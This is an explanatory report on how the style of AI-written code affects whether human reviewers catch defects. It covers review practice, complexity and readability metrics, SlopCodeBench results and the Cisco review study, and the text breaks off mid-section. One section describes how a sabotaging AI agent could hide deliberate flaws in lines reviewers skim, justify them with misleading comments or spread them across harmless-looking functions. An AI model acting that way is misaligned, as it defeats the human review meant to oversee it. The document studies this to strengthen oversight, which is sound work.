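# AI coding style and human code review: what helps reviewers catch flaws and sabotage

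## How people review AI-written code and what style can change

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is added. Teams do this to find faults and to keep one another informed about how their software works. More and more of these changes now come from coding agents, which are AI systems that take a task in plain language, edit files across a project, run the tests and return finished work. In many teams, a person still decides whether to accept that work. How much the agent writes, how many comments it adds and how many pieces it splits the work into affect how much that person has to read and what they notice.

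People usually review code as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before it is merged into a project. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request on the code-hosting site contains a written description and discussion, the history of the change, the results of automated checks such as tests, and a "diff", which shows how the new files differ from the old ones.

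GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises reviewers to take one file at a time, commenting on particular lines and clicking "Viewed" to collapse each finished file. A progress bar counts these clicks, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer read the files. At the end, reviewers comment, approve or request changes. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and a person who assigned a task to Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, cannot approve the resulting pull request. A project can require an approving review before merging, though its owners and administrators can still merge without one. Where approval is required, the ban on self-approval brings in a second person, but nothing ensures that this person reads the code.

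### Why review carries so much of the oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at one large technology company, and found four kinds of oversight work: configuring an agent beforehand, planning with it, watching it run, and reviewing what it produced. The developers did little watching and discussed review the most. Agents work largely alone, so the finished diff is often the first thing a person looks at closely. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats review as a critical point of human oversight. But code review does not cover everything an agent does, because agents also run commands and install software, and the effects of those actions may never appear in the code (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

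Review is also under strain. Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September (Anthropic, 2026). *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the lines of code in each change that a person landed rose 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now sends out roughly three times as much code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, in which 45% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.

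Some teams have responded by limiting which changes people read. Anthropic's model Claude writes about 90% of the code of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) explain in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that other agents review each change on that team, and a classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. They consider "did a human read the code?" an imprecise proxy for what could go wrong. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, argues for review by exception, with experienced people looking at changes that are fundamental to the architecture, security-sensitive or worrying. Under both approaches, people read fewer changes, but they read the ones where a missed flaw would do the most harm, so the style of those changes still matters.

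Pull requests in open-source projects often get little visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests on GitHub and found no recorded review on 61% of them and visible human participation on only 16%. AI authorship doesn't seem to explain the low participation, because in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's.

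### Coverage and recognition

To find a defect by reading, a reviewer has to do two things: read the flawed lines with attention, and then see that they are wrong. Call the chance of the first *coverage* and the chance of the second, given the first, *recognition*. The detection rate, the share of the defects present that reviewers find, is then

detection rate = coverage × recognition

Two developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues show how each factor can fail. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". This developer's coverage was nearly complete, but their recognition of errors was probably poor. Another found it easier to go through an agent's test results than its code. If a reviewer reads only the test results, coverage is close to zero, and skill at spotting errors doesn't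 help with a defect that the tests don't exercise. Both habits can lead to a false approval, in which a reviewer judges wrong code to be correct.

Coding style is hard to judge by intuition. For example, an agent might be able to write the same feature in 200 dense lines or in 600 lines with comments and many small functions (these numbers are invented).

- With the short version, the reviewer reads 80% of the code attentively and recognises half of the flaws they read. The detection rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.
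- With the long version, recognition rises to 70% because each piece is easier to follow, but coverage falls to 40%. The detection rate is 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%.

The reviewer of the long version understands more of what they read but finds fewer defects. Because coverage has halved, recognition would have to double, to 100%, for them to find as many defects as the reviewer of the short version. If coverage had fallen only to 60%, they would have found slightly more, at 42%.

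The formula is a rough aid to thinking and has not been fitted to data. Its two factors are not independent, since a tired reader probably skips more and misjudges more. Reviewers also choose where to look, often at code that seems risky, so they may recognize flaws at a different rate at work than in an experiment that makes them read every line. People sometimes find defects by running the program, without reading the flawed lines.

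### What style could change

This section considers three properties of code, each of which could plausibly raise or lower the detection rate. *Verbosity* means that code is longer than its function needs, through redundancy or duplication. *Documentation* means the comments in the code and the description that comes with the change. *Separation* means dividing code into small functions, files or changes, each with one job.

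| Property | How it might help | How it might hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Recognition rises if spelled-out steps are easier to follow than a dense expression | Coverage falls because more lines compete for the same attention |
| Documentation | Recognition rises if a comment states an intention that the code fails to meet; coverage rises if a description directs the reader to the risky part | Recognition falls if the reader believes the comment and does not check the code; coverage falls because the text itself takes time |
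| Separation | Recognition rises if a reader can judge each piece alone; coverage rises if people finish reading small changes | Recognition falls for faults that arise between pieces; coverage falls if the reader has to open many files to follow one path |

Over-defensive code is a common form of verbosity in AI output. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, the PyTorch contributor ezyang complains about models that put error handlers everywhere or check a variable's type when the rest of the system already guarantees it. Such checks add lines, which can affect coverage. They can also make recognition harder, because the reader has to know what the rest of the system guarantees before they can tell a pointless check from a necessary one.

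### The case for explicit code and the case against it

One position is that explicit, documented, modular code lets people verify what an AI did. Dhanorkar and colleagues come close to this view. They attribute much of the difficulty of review to developers' distance from code they did not write, and they recommend that tools show the agent's intent, reasoning and proposed tests next to the diff. One of their interviewees asks the agent to diagram the data flow in a big pull request before judging it. GitHub suggests "stacked" pull requests, which break a large change into a chain of smaller ones for separate review. ezyang argues that if a diff is hard to understand, the person submitting it should have the model try other approaches until the result is obviously correct, since generating code now takes little effort.

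All this assumes that nobody can hold a large change in mind at once. If each piece is small and comes with a statement of what it should do, the reader can check one against the other. Extra length is more of a side effect, since comments, rationales and function boundaries all take up lines. None of these writers wants it for its own sake, and ezyang plainly dislikes it.

The opposing view is that the volume of AI-written code exhausts reviewers and its polish reassures them. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. An agent can now produce a thousand well-formatted lines in less time than it takes to read a paragraph, but people read no faster than before. Osmani is not pessimistic about this and uses agents to sort incoming pull requests. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use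 AI for pull requests and code reviews*, finds that pull request descriptions written with an agent's help are complete but so long that just working out what the pull request is about takes a lot of time.

The fullest argument about polish comes from the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026). He argues that programmers who change unfamiliar code by hand must first understand it, or the change will most likely fail. Reviewers lack this safeguard when an AI-generated change has already passed its automated tests. They can accept the change in the mistaken belief that they understand it, and nothing in the process will correct them.

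So the reviewer has to judge their own understanding, and Spinellis gives four reasons to expect them to do it badly:

- People with little competence tend to overrate it (the Dunning–Kruger effect), which puts junior programmers at more risk.
- People believe they understand how things work in far more depth than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and first showed it with devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers.
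- Many human errors have causes, such as a slip or a fixed idea, that a second person may see past by thinking differently. A language model's code looks plausibly correct even when it is faulty.
- People check less when an automated system has already given an answer (automation bias). They accept its wrong suggestions, and they also miss problems that it failed to address.

In terms of the model, automation bias mostly threatens coverage and the other three mostly threaten recognition. Spinellis's argument is good, but it takes its evidence from other tasks and includes no measurements of code reviewers. Part of it also applies to any code review, since a reviewer can approve a colleague's change without understanding it. But the colleague normally had to understand the code to write it, while an agent's change may be code that nobody has understood.

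Some evidence goes against the idea that polish reassures people. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 64.9% initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving AI-authored ones. But the respondents were describing their own standards, and a wary reviewer can still run out of time or be fooled.

Much of the disagreement is over whether the main limit is coverage (how much of the change reviewers read) or recognition (whether they notice a flaw in what they read). If reviewers will read the whole change anyway, explanation and structure can only help with recognition, and a few hundred extra lines do little harm beyond taking more time. If they will spend ten minutes on the change whatever its length, each added line they read leaves another unread. But even a very short change can hide a serious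 flaw. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine and would have broken a service's login system. An AI reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it on their own. Since one line is easy to read in full, the difficulty was in recognizing the flaw.

### Accidental defects and sabotage

A defect is any flaw in the code, accidental or deliberate. Sabotage is a defect that the code's author, here an AI system, adds deliberately and intends to go unnoticed. The diff does not show intent, so the same wrong line could be an accident or sabotage.

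The difference between accidental defects and sabotage matters for style because an accidental defect falls wherever the model went wrong, sometimes in lines that everyone reads. A sabotaging model can choose lines that reviewers skim, so the average share of a change that reviewers read overstates the chance that anyone reads the sabotage. It can also write a comment that makes the bad line seem justified, or spread the harm over several functions that each look harmless. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* summarises an experiment in which most developers missed an agent's sabotage, mainly because they did not look, while their trust in coding agents rose.

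### Why comments, approvals and satisfaction do not measure detection

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many defects the code contained. Nobody knows this for an ordinary pull request, so researchers and companies tend to report what they can count.

Comment counts are a poor guide to how well people review code, although comments are the easiest thing to count. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of discussion over AI-generated code than over human-written code. They may have caught more problems, there may have been more to catch, or the code may have confused them. Many comments also don't assess the code. Duma and colleagues classed 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests as instructions to an AI agent, and their category for human review also includes remarks like "thanks". A lack of comments is no better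 guide, because a maintainer may read a change closely and write nothing.

Approvals are worse evidence, since a mistaken approval looks the same in the record as a correct one. Later reverts help only a little. Osmani, Lunt and Wang report that the share of merged changes their team had to revert fell by more than 40% between June and September 2026. That is encouraging for accidental flaws that surface quickly, but someone has to notice a problem before the team can revert it, and sabotage is designed to go unnoticed.

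Satisfaction figures are incomplete in a similar way. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that reviews every internal pull request and draws positive reactions from developers more than 80% of the time. Anthropic reports that its engineers mark under 1% of its review tool's findings as incorrect. Both figures cover only the findings the tools made, so they don't show how many defects the tools missed.

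Reviewers' confidence is also not a reliable sign that they fixed a defect. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence, because the experimenters planted the defects themselves. The study distinguished how carefully people thought they had checked an agent's work, what they visibly did to check it, and whether they fixed the defect. In 43 programming tasks, participants submitted code with the hidden defect unresolved. In 34 of those tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

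## How code style is measured and what AI agents write

Researchers can measure how long or tangled code is with tools that count lines, branches or repeated passages. These tools can score half a million functions, far more than a panel of reviewers could read. But the scores don't directly measure how easily people understand the code. Before using them to compare agents' code with people's, it helps to know what each score is based on and how well it tracks human understanding.

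### Branches and nesting

Thomas McCabe proposed *cyclomatic complexity* in 1976, and it is still widely used. It is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. Tools calculate it by counting the decision points, such as `if` statements and loops, and adding one. A function with no decision points has a complexity of 1, and a function with three `if` statements has a complexity of 4.

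This count does not depend on how the branches are arranged. Three `if` statements in a row score 4, and so do three nested `if` statements, although a reader of the innermost one has to keep three conditions in mind at once. *Cognitive complexity*, which G. Ann Campbell published in 2018, is meant to measure that extra work. It adds one point for each break in the straight-line flow, plus one for every level of nesting around the break. The three statements in a row score 3, and the nested ones score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

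Cyclomatic complexity can also be higher than cognitive complexity. A `switch` statement that picks one of ten cases has a cyclomatic complexity of 11, which many tools would report as too high. Its cognitive complexity is only 1, because Campbell counts the whole statement as a single break in the code's flow, reasoning that people read a flat list of cases easily.

### Readability scores learned from people

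Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer collected people's ratings of short pieces of code, measured 25 features of each piece, such as indentation and line length, and fitted a model that predicts the rating from the features. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues later added features of the wording, such as how precise the names are and how well the comments agree with the code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) combined these with two further sets of features, which describe how densely the code packs information and its shape on the screen.

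Ye and colleagues trained and tested their model on 360 snippets that human experts had labelled as readable or not. The best version agreed with the experts on 77.5% of snippets it had not seen in training. A version using only Buse and Weimer's features agreed on 72.1%, and one using only the wording features agreed on 64.2%.

This kind of score estimates whether people would call the code readable, and even the best version gets more than one snippet in five wrong. It is therefore closer to measuring what code reviewers prefer than what flaws they find.

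### Whether the scores predict understanding

These measures can all be computed without running the code. If an agent writes `<` where the program needs `<=`, the complexity and line count stay the same, and the readability score hardly changes. Ye and colleagues compared the readability scores of AI solutions that passed their tests with those that failed, and found no significant difference (p = 0.27). Only about one in twenty solutions to their puzzles failed, so they may have missed a small effect, but a reviewer could not have used the score to pick out the wrong solutions.

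Predicting whether a person understands the code is a fairer test of a metric. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino et al., 2019) compared 121 metrics with 444 evaluations by 63 developers. None of the metrics, including those for complexity and readability, captured understanding, and models that combined several metrics did only somewhat better.

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) found somewhat more support for cognitive complexity when they pooled about 24,000 evaluations of 427 snippets from earlier studies. People took longer to understand code with higher cognitive complexity and rated it as harder to understand. The results were mixed on whether they also answered more questions about it incorrectly. The metric therefore seems to be a fair guide to how long a reviewer will need to understand a change, but it is unclear whether reviewers also make more mistakes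 on more complex code.

An experiment on code review gives complexity more weight. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes. Each set included a proposed revision, which is an edit that someone suggests in response to a reviewer's comment and others can accept in one action. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was labeled as a person's or an AI's, and they controlled for whether the revision was correct.

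Participants could make a mistake by accepting an incorrect revision, which the researchers call over-compliance, or by rejecting a correct one. Those who reviewed complex code accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

Over-compliance amounts to false approval, so this is direct evidence that a property of code can make reviewers approve mistakes. The participants had to decide on a particular revision, so they knew where to look, and they probably had more trouble recognizing mistakes than covering the code. Singh and colleagues had expected this result. They reasoned that complex code adds to mental load and uncertainty, and that people under load rely on whatever suggestion is available.

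The experiment compared only two levels of complexity, so it can't show where the harm begins or justify any particular cut-off. Judging one suggested edit is also easier than searching a whole pull request for a flaw that may not exist. In a large change, complexity might do more harm by tiring the reviewer, or it might help by drawing attention to the risky part.

### How SlopCodeBench scores a growing program

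Most tests of coding agents set one task with a complete specification, and the agent never has to build on its own earlier code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires this, using 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and has to extend the code it left at the previous one. It keeps the files but not the earlier conversation.

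In one problem, the agent first builds a command-line tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. It then has to add, in order, support for JavaScript and C++, search by code structure, automatic fixes, and support for three more languages. An agent that tied its first version closely to Python has to rewrite a lot of it. The specifications describe only what the program should do when run, and the agent never sees the tests, so it chooses the internal design itself.

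Orlanski and colleagues scored the code at each checkpoint in two ways. *Structural erosion* is about how far a program's complexity has gathered in a few tangled functions. They first give each function a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(source lines)

Taking the square root keeps sheer length from dominating the result. Erosion is then a share of the total:

erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

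Suppose a program has four functions (the numbers are invented):

- One large function has a complexity of 16 and 64 lines, so its mass is 16 × 8 = 128.
- Three small functions each have a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, so each has a mass of 4 × 4 = 16, or 48 together.
- Erosion is 128 ÷ (128 + 48) = 0.73.

Now someone splits the large function into four functions of 16 lines each, with complexities of 5, 5, 5 and 4. No function has a complexity above 10 any more, so erosion drops to 0. The program still makes the same decisions, but its total complexity rises from 28 to 31 because each function's count starts at one.

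Whether the code has become clearer depends on where it was split. If each new function does one recognisable job and has a good name, the code is probably easier to read. If the splits are arbitrary, the reader has to jump between four places to follow what used to be one passage. Erosion is 0 in both cases. The cut-off is also abrupt, since a function with a complexity of 10 adds nothing to the numerator, while one with 11 adds its whole mass.

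*Verbosity*, as the benchmark measures it, is also a share, this time of the lines of code (LOC):

verbosity = lines that are flagged or cloned ÷ LOC

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are cloned or flagged. A line is cloned if it belongs to a passage with the same structure as another passage, and flagged if it matches one of 137 wasteful patterns the researchers listed. If a 100-line program has 20 flagged lines and 30 cloned lines, and 10 of these are both, its verbosity is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4. Because verbosity measures the proportion of padding, a long program can score lower than a short one even though a reviewer has more to read.

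Orlanski and colleagues drew the 137 patterns from wasteful code they had observed, accepted good practice and common complaints on social media, so the patterns are partly a matter of taste. For example, the researchers treat a variable used only once as waste. Such a variable can be clutter, but sometimes a well-chosen name is the quickest way to explain a step. Orlanski and colleagues did not test whether the flagged lines slow reviewers down or mislead them.

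### What fifteen models wrote

The researchers ran 15 models. Four were Anthropic's (Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and six were OpenAI's (GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.3 Spark, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5). The others were Cursor's Composer 2, Z.ai's GLM 5.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and MiniMax M2.7. Newer models have come out since, and their scores may differ.

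No model completed all the checkpoints of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.

For example, in a problem called "forge", Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a `main` function that began with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and used a standard Python library to read the user's command-line options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The model had replaced the library with its own loop, in which seven options each had the same pair of branches. A reviewer has to check that none of these fourteen nearly identical branches differs where it shouldn't.

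Repetition generally accounted for most of the growth in verbosity. Over the course of a problem, duplicated structure grew by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns grew by only 0.3%.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 open-source Python repositories, ranging from hobby projects to major frameworks.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human repositories, average | 0.19 | 0.34 |
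| Agents' checkpoints, average | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 (lowest of the 15 models on both) | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2.6 (highest on verbosity, level with Claude Opus 4.7 on erosion) | 0.51 | 0.76 |

On average, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the human code and 2.0 times as eroded. Only 18 of the 473 repositories were more verbose than the agents' average. OpenAI's erosion scores fell from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's rose from 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7.

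The gap is large, but the human and agent code were written under different conditions. The human code came from maintained projects, where people often tidy one another's work. The agents worked alone and were told they only needed to write a program that met the specification. Adding a request for clean code to the prompt lowered both scores.

The comparison of growth rates is less reliable. Per step, verbosity grew nearly seven times as fast in the agents' code as in the human code, and erosion grew five times as fast. But a step for the agents was a whole new feature, while a step for the human projects was the interval between two commits (saved changes) that the researchers had sampled from the project's history.

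High scores are not always a bad sign either. Transformers, a widely used machine-learning library, has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. This repeats a lot of code but lets a reader study one model in one place. The scientific library SciPy has an erosion score of 0.44, well above the human average.

Orlanski and colleagues also checked whether erosion at one checkpoint predicted results at the next. Erosion had almost no correlation with the share of tests the agent then passed (−0.02) and a weak one with the cost of running the next checkpoint (0.17). Line count correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50). These figures are about agents extending code and may not apply to people reading it. Even so, anyone using erosion as a stand-in for difficulty would first need to show that it works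 better than line count.

### Why single functions look better

AI code compares much better with human code when researchers score one function at a time. Ye and colleagues took 2,735 programming tasks with human solutions from before 2022: 1,000 from open-source projects and 1,735 from the programming puzzle website LeetCode. They gave the tasks to GPT-5, Claude 4.6, DeepSeek-V4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 and scored the results with their readability model.

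The AI solution scored higher than the human one 57.5% of the time on the open-source tasks and 51.2% of the time on the puzzles. The difference was statistically significant but small (effect size 0.10). Ye and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of code are broadly comparable in readability.

They then read 1,000 pairs of solutions to see what made the worse one in each pair hard to read. In human code, the problems were mostly formatting, layout and wording, and the most frequent complaints were missing comments and inconsistent style. In AI code, the problems were mostly wording and too much information, such as needlessly complex logic and comments that repeat what the code makes clear. So human and AI code with the same average score can be hard to read for different reasons. A reviewer used to filling in explanations that colleagues left out may have less practice at spotting unnecessary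 explanation or logic.

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) found in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* that AI code was simpler than human code. They took about 285,000 Python functions and 222,000 Java functions from open-source projects and had three models rewrite each function from its description. The human Python functions averaged 12.7 lines, with a cyclomatic complexity of 4.0. Depending on the model, the AI versions averaged 4.5 to 6.9 lines, with a complexity of 1.8 to 2.5. Java showed the same pattern. The AI code also used a smaller vocabulary, so Cotroneo and colleagues call it more repetitive.

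Short code is good for coverage if it does the same job, but the AI-written functions may often have failed to do so. Cotroneo and colleagues examined the functions without running them, so they could not check whether the AI versions worked. The checking tool raised 213,264 warnings about unused inputs in the Python functions written by one model, Qwen2.5-Coder. A function that ignores one of its inputs has probably skipped part of the task.

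The scanner flagged possible security vulnerabilities more often in the models' simpler code than in the human code. In Python, it flagged 5.6% of the human functions and 5.7% to 8.0% of the AI-written ones, depending on the model. In Java, it flagged 3.0% of the human functions and 6.1% to 19.6% of the AI-written ones. A warning doesn't prove that a vulnerability exists, but these results don't support the idea that low complexity means few defects.

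In the same data, whether the AI or the human Python code is more complex per line depends on the metric. Dividing average complexity by average length gives 0.36 to 0.41 per line for the AI code and 0.31 for the human code. But every function starts with a complexity of one, which inflates the figure for short functions. Counting only the decision points gives 0.19 to 0.21 per line for the AI code and 0.23 for the human code.

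AI code was comparable to human code or simpler in these studies, but twice as eroded in SlopCodeBench. The age of the models explains a little of the difference. Cotroneo and colleagues used GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are now old and tended to give brief answers. But Ye and colleagues tested models of about the same generation as those in SlopCodeBench, so age can't be the whole explanation.

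The size of the task probably matters more. Ye and colleagues kept only human functions of 5 to 100 lines, and models rarely need a 240-line `main` to match those. When functions have an average complexity of 4 or less, few will be above 10, so erosion would be low for humans and models alike. Scoring each function alone also hides duplication, because a function can look good even if it nearly repeats another one elsewhere in the program. The models also wrote each function once, from scratch, and never had to fit a new requirement into old code.

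So current models seem to write decent individual functions but worse programs overall. This is a problem for code review, because a pull request mostly shows reviewers the functions. A new function may duplicate one in a file that the change doesn't touch, and a function that has been growing for months gains only a few lines at a time.

### Duplicated code in real pull requests

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for this kind of duplication in pull requests. They found little difference between agents and people on ordinary measures. Across 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, agents added an average of 23.8 lines per changed file and people added 23.0. Very few changes by either were highly complex.

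To measure duplication, they turned each function into a list of numbers representing what it does, so that functions with similar behaviour get similar lists even if their wording differs. They compared every new function in a pull request with every function already in the project, leaving out functions that the author had only moved or renamed. The pull request's score was the similarity of its closest match, which shows how near the author came to rewriting something that already existed.

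Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 on this score, compared with 0.153 for people's. Because the score records the worst case, a pull request that adds more functions has more chances of a close match, which may explain part of the gap. All 617 pull requests came from one project, crewAI. But the result agrees with SlopCodeBench, where most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication.

Duplicated code tends to cause harm later. If both copies of a function contain the same mistake, a developer may fix one and not know about the other. A reviewer can read every changed line carefully and still miss the duplication, because noticing it requires knowing the rest of the project.

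Huang and colleagues also ran the reviewers' comments through a program that classifies emotions. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests showed more joy and sadness than comments on people's, and less anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers think plausible-looking code makes reviewers less careful, so they miss duplication.

The tone of a comment is weak evidence that reviewers are less careful with AI-written code. People may have less reason to get angry at a machine, and the classifier was trained on general English, so it could misread technical discussion. Huang and colleagues did not check whether reviewers had noticed the duplication, and a polite comment can still point out a fault. Most of the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, which doesn't suggest that they review them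 less carefully, though these are self-reports.

### Whether other developers can extend the code

If AI code is harder to understand, developers who inherit it should take longer to change it. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. They worked on a web application for finding recipes, with about 2,000 lines of Java. The researchers had deliberately made its code poor and planted a bug in it.

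In the first phase, participants added a filter for total cooking time, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and added a filter for cost per serving, all without AI. The researchers timed them and scored the finished code with CodeHealth, a rating from 1 to 10 that drops for each of more than 25 known signs of hard-to-maintain code. CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, employs the study's first author.

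Participants who inherited AI-assisted code were slightly faster, and their finished code had slightly higher CodeHealth, but neither difference was statistically significant overall. CodeHealth was significantly higher when the first developer was a habitual AI user. Borg and colleagues saw no warning signs that AI-assisted code is harder to maintain. In the first phase, using an AI assistant cut the median task time by 30.7%.

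This is better evidence about understanding than any metric, because people had to work with the code. It is also some evidence against the fear that AI-assisted code is generally harder for the next person to work with. But finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of code are equally good. The researchers also assigned developers to use AI in the first phase based on experience and preference, so the two sets of solutions differed in who wrote them as well as in whether AI was used.

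The trial took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Participants mostly used tools that complete a line or answer questions in a chat, and they were asked to write code that is easy to read and maintain. A person had therefore shaped each solution before anyone else saw it, and each solution had grown by only one feature. In SlopCodeBench, no person edited the agents' code, and the agents kept building on it for up to eight rounds. Also, nobody in the trial had to approve another person's change, and reviewers don't get the warning that a developer gets when a new feature fails.

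## How the amount of code affects the share of defects found

Coding agents tend to write long, repetitive programs, which give reviewers more to read. This doesn't necessarily reduce the share of defects reviewers find, since they could take longer. A well-known industry study from 2006 looked at the effect of size, but the total number of defects in the code was unknown.

### The Cisco study

SmartBear, a company that sold code review tools, ran the study at the network equipment maker Cisco. Over ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's teleconferencing software before it entered the shared code. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, told Dr. Dobb's that the developers used SmartBear's review tool, which recorded the lines under review, the time spent and the defects logged.

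SmartBear summarised its advice in CM Crossroads:

- Review about 200 lines at a time, and never more than 400.
- Read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. Above 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer probably isn't looking at the code.
- Stop after about an hour. SmartBear reached this limit by combining the other two, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour take one hour, and added that many other studies support it.
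- Expect to find about 15 defects an hour.

It also recommended that authors annotate their changes for the reviewer, on evidence that people can read in two opposite ways.

The developers at Cisco may not have worked within these limits. If all 3.2 million lines were under review, the average review covered 1,280 lines, although a few very large changes could account for much of that. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023) surveyed 75 practitioners, whose median answer for the largest acceptable review was 800 lines, twice SmartBear's maximum. This measures how much code people are willing to review, which may be more than they can review well.

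*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a sceptical blog post about the study, explains how SmartBear counted defects. The company did not fully trust the defects in its database, so it read the discussions in 300 of the 2,500 reviews, chosen at random. It counted any code change that would not have happened without the review as a defect, so a renamed variable could count. Reviewers found an average of 32 defects per 1,000 lines, but found none in 61% of the reviews.

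### What defects per thousand lines can show

SmartBear based its size limit on *defect density*, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, which dropped sharply in reviews of more than 200 lines. It used density to measure how effective a review was. It reasoned that if two people review the same code, the one who finds more defects is more effective, and that dividing by the number of lines extends the comparison to reviews of different amounts of code. Comparing two reviews of the same code is fair because both people face the same defects, but dividing by the number of lines works only if every 1,000 lines contain about the same number of defects, and SmartBear didn't know how many any of the changes contained.

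Density can also fall when reviewers are just as good as before. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the change:

- An hour on 200 lines gives 15 defects, or 75 per thousand lines.
- An hour on 1,000 lines also gives 15 defects, or 15 per thousand lines.

The reviewer was just as skilled but spent a fifth as much time on each line of the longer change, so the number of defects found per thousand lines fell by four fifths. With five hours for the longer change, they would again have found 75 per thousand.

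Under the same assumption, an hour's review gives a density of 150 at 100 lines, 75 at 200, 38 at 400 and 19 at 800. Nothing special happens around 200 lines, but the graph falls steeply at first and then flattens, which can look like a limit there.

The speed limit has a similar problem, because defect density equals defects per hour divided by lines per hour. A reviewer who found a constant 15 defects an hour would match the study's average density of 32 defects per thousand lines when reading about 470 lines an hour. SmartBear reported that reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour were above average, and that those faster than 450 were below average in 87% of cases. Both thresholds are close to the 470 that follows from division alone. Fast reading can still do harm, since a reviewer who doubles their speed but finds the same number of defects an hour misses a larger share of the defects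 they pass. But the loss would be gradual, and the data give no reason to think that 400 lines an hour is safe.

The constant rate is only approximate. According to the blog post, reviewers found fewer than 20 defects an hour in 94% of reviews, regardless of size. They found none in most of the reviews in the sample, so 20 an hour looks more like an upper limit than a steady rate.

According to the blog post, though, SmartBear found no clear relationship between the size of a change and how fast people read it. If people read large changes at the same speed as small ones, they spent longer on them, and a fixed review time can't fully explain the fall in density. Some small reviews did have unusually high hourly rates. Small changes may also have contained more defects per line. For example, a 100-line fix to tricky logic plausibly has more defects per line than a 2,000-line change that mostly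 moves code around.

The study is still useful as a record of ordinary paid work on a real product. It suggests that reviewers rarely find more than about 20 defects an hour, so a team that sends them three times as much code should expect to give them more time. It does not show that splitting a 1,000-line change into five parts helps. If each part gets its own hour, the reviewer may find more defects simply because they spent five hours instead of one.

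### An experiment with a known number of defects

In *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) planted most of the defects themselves, so they could calculate the share that reviewers found. Fifty people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed three changes to an open-source text editor in a browser tool that resembled ordinary review software. The defects ranged from misspelled messages to a fault that could make the program stall. Everyone reviewed a small change first and then two large ones in random order, with no time limit.

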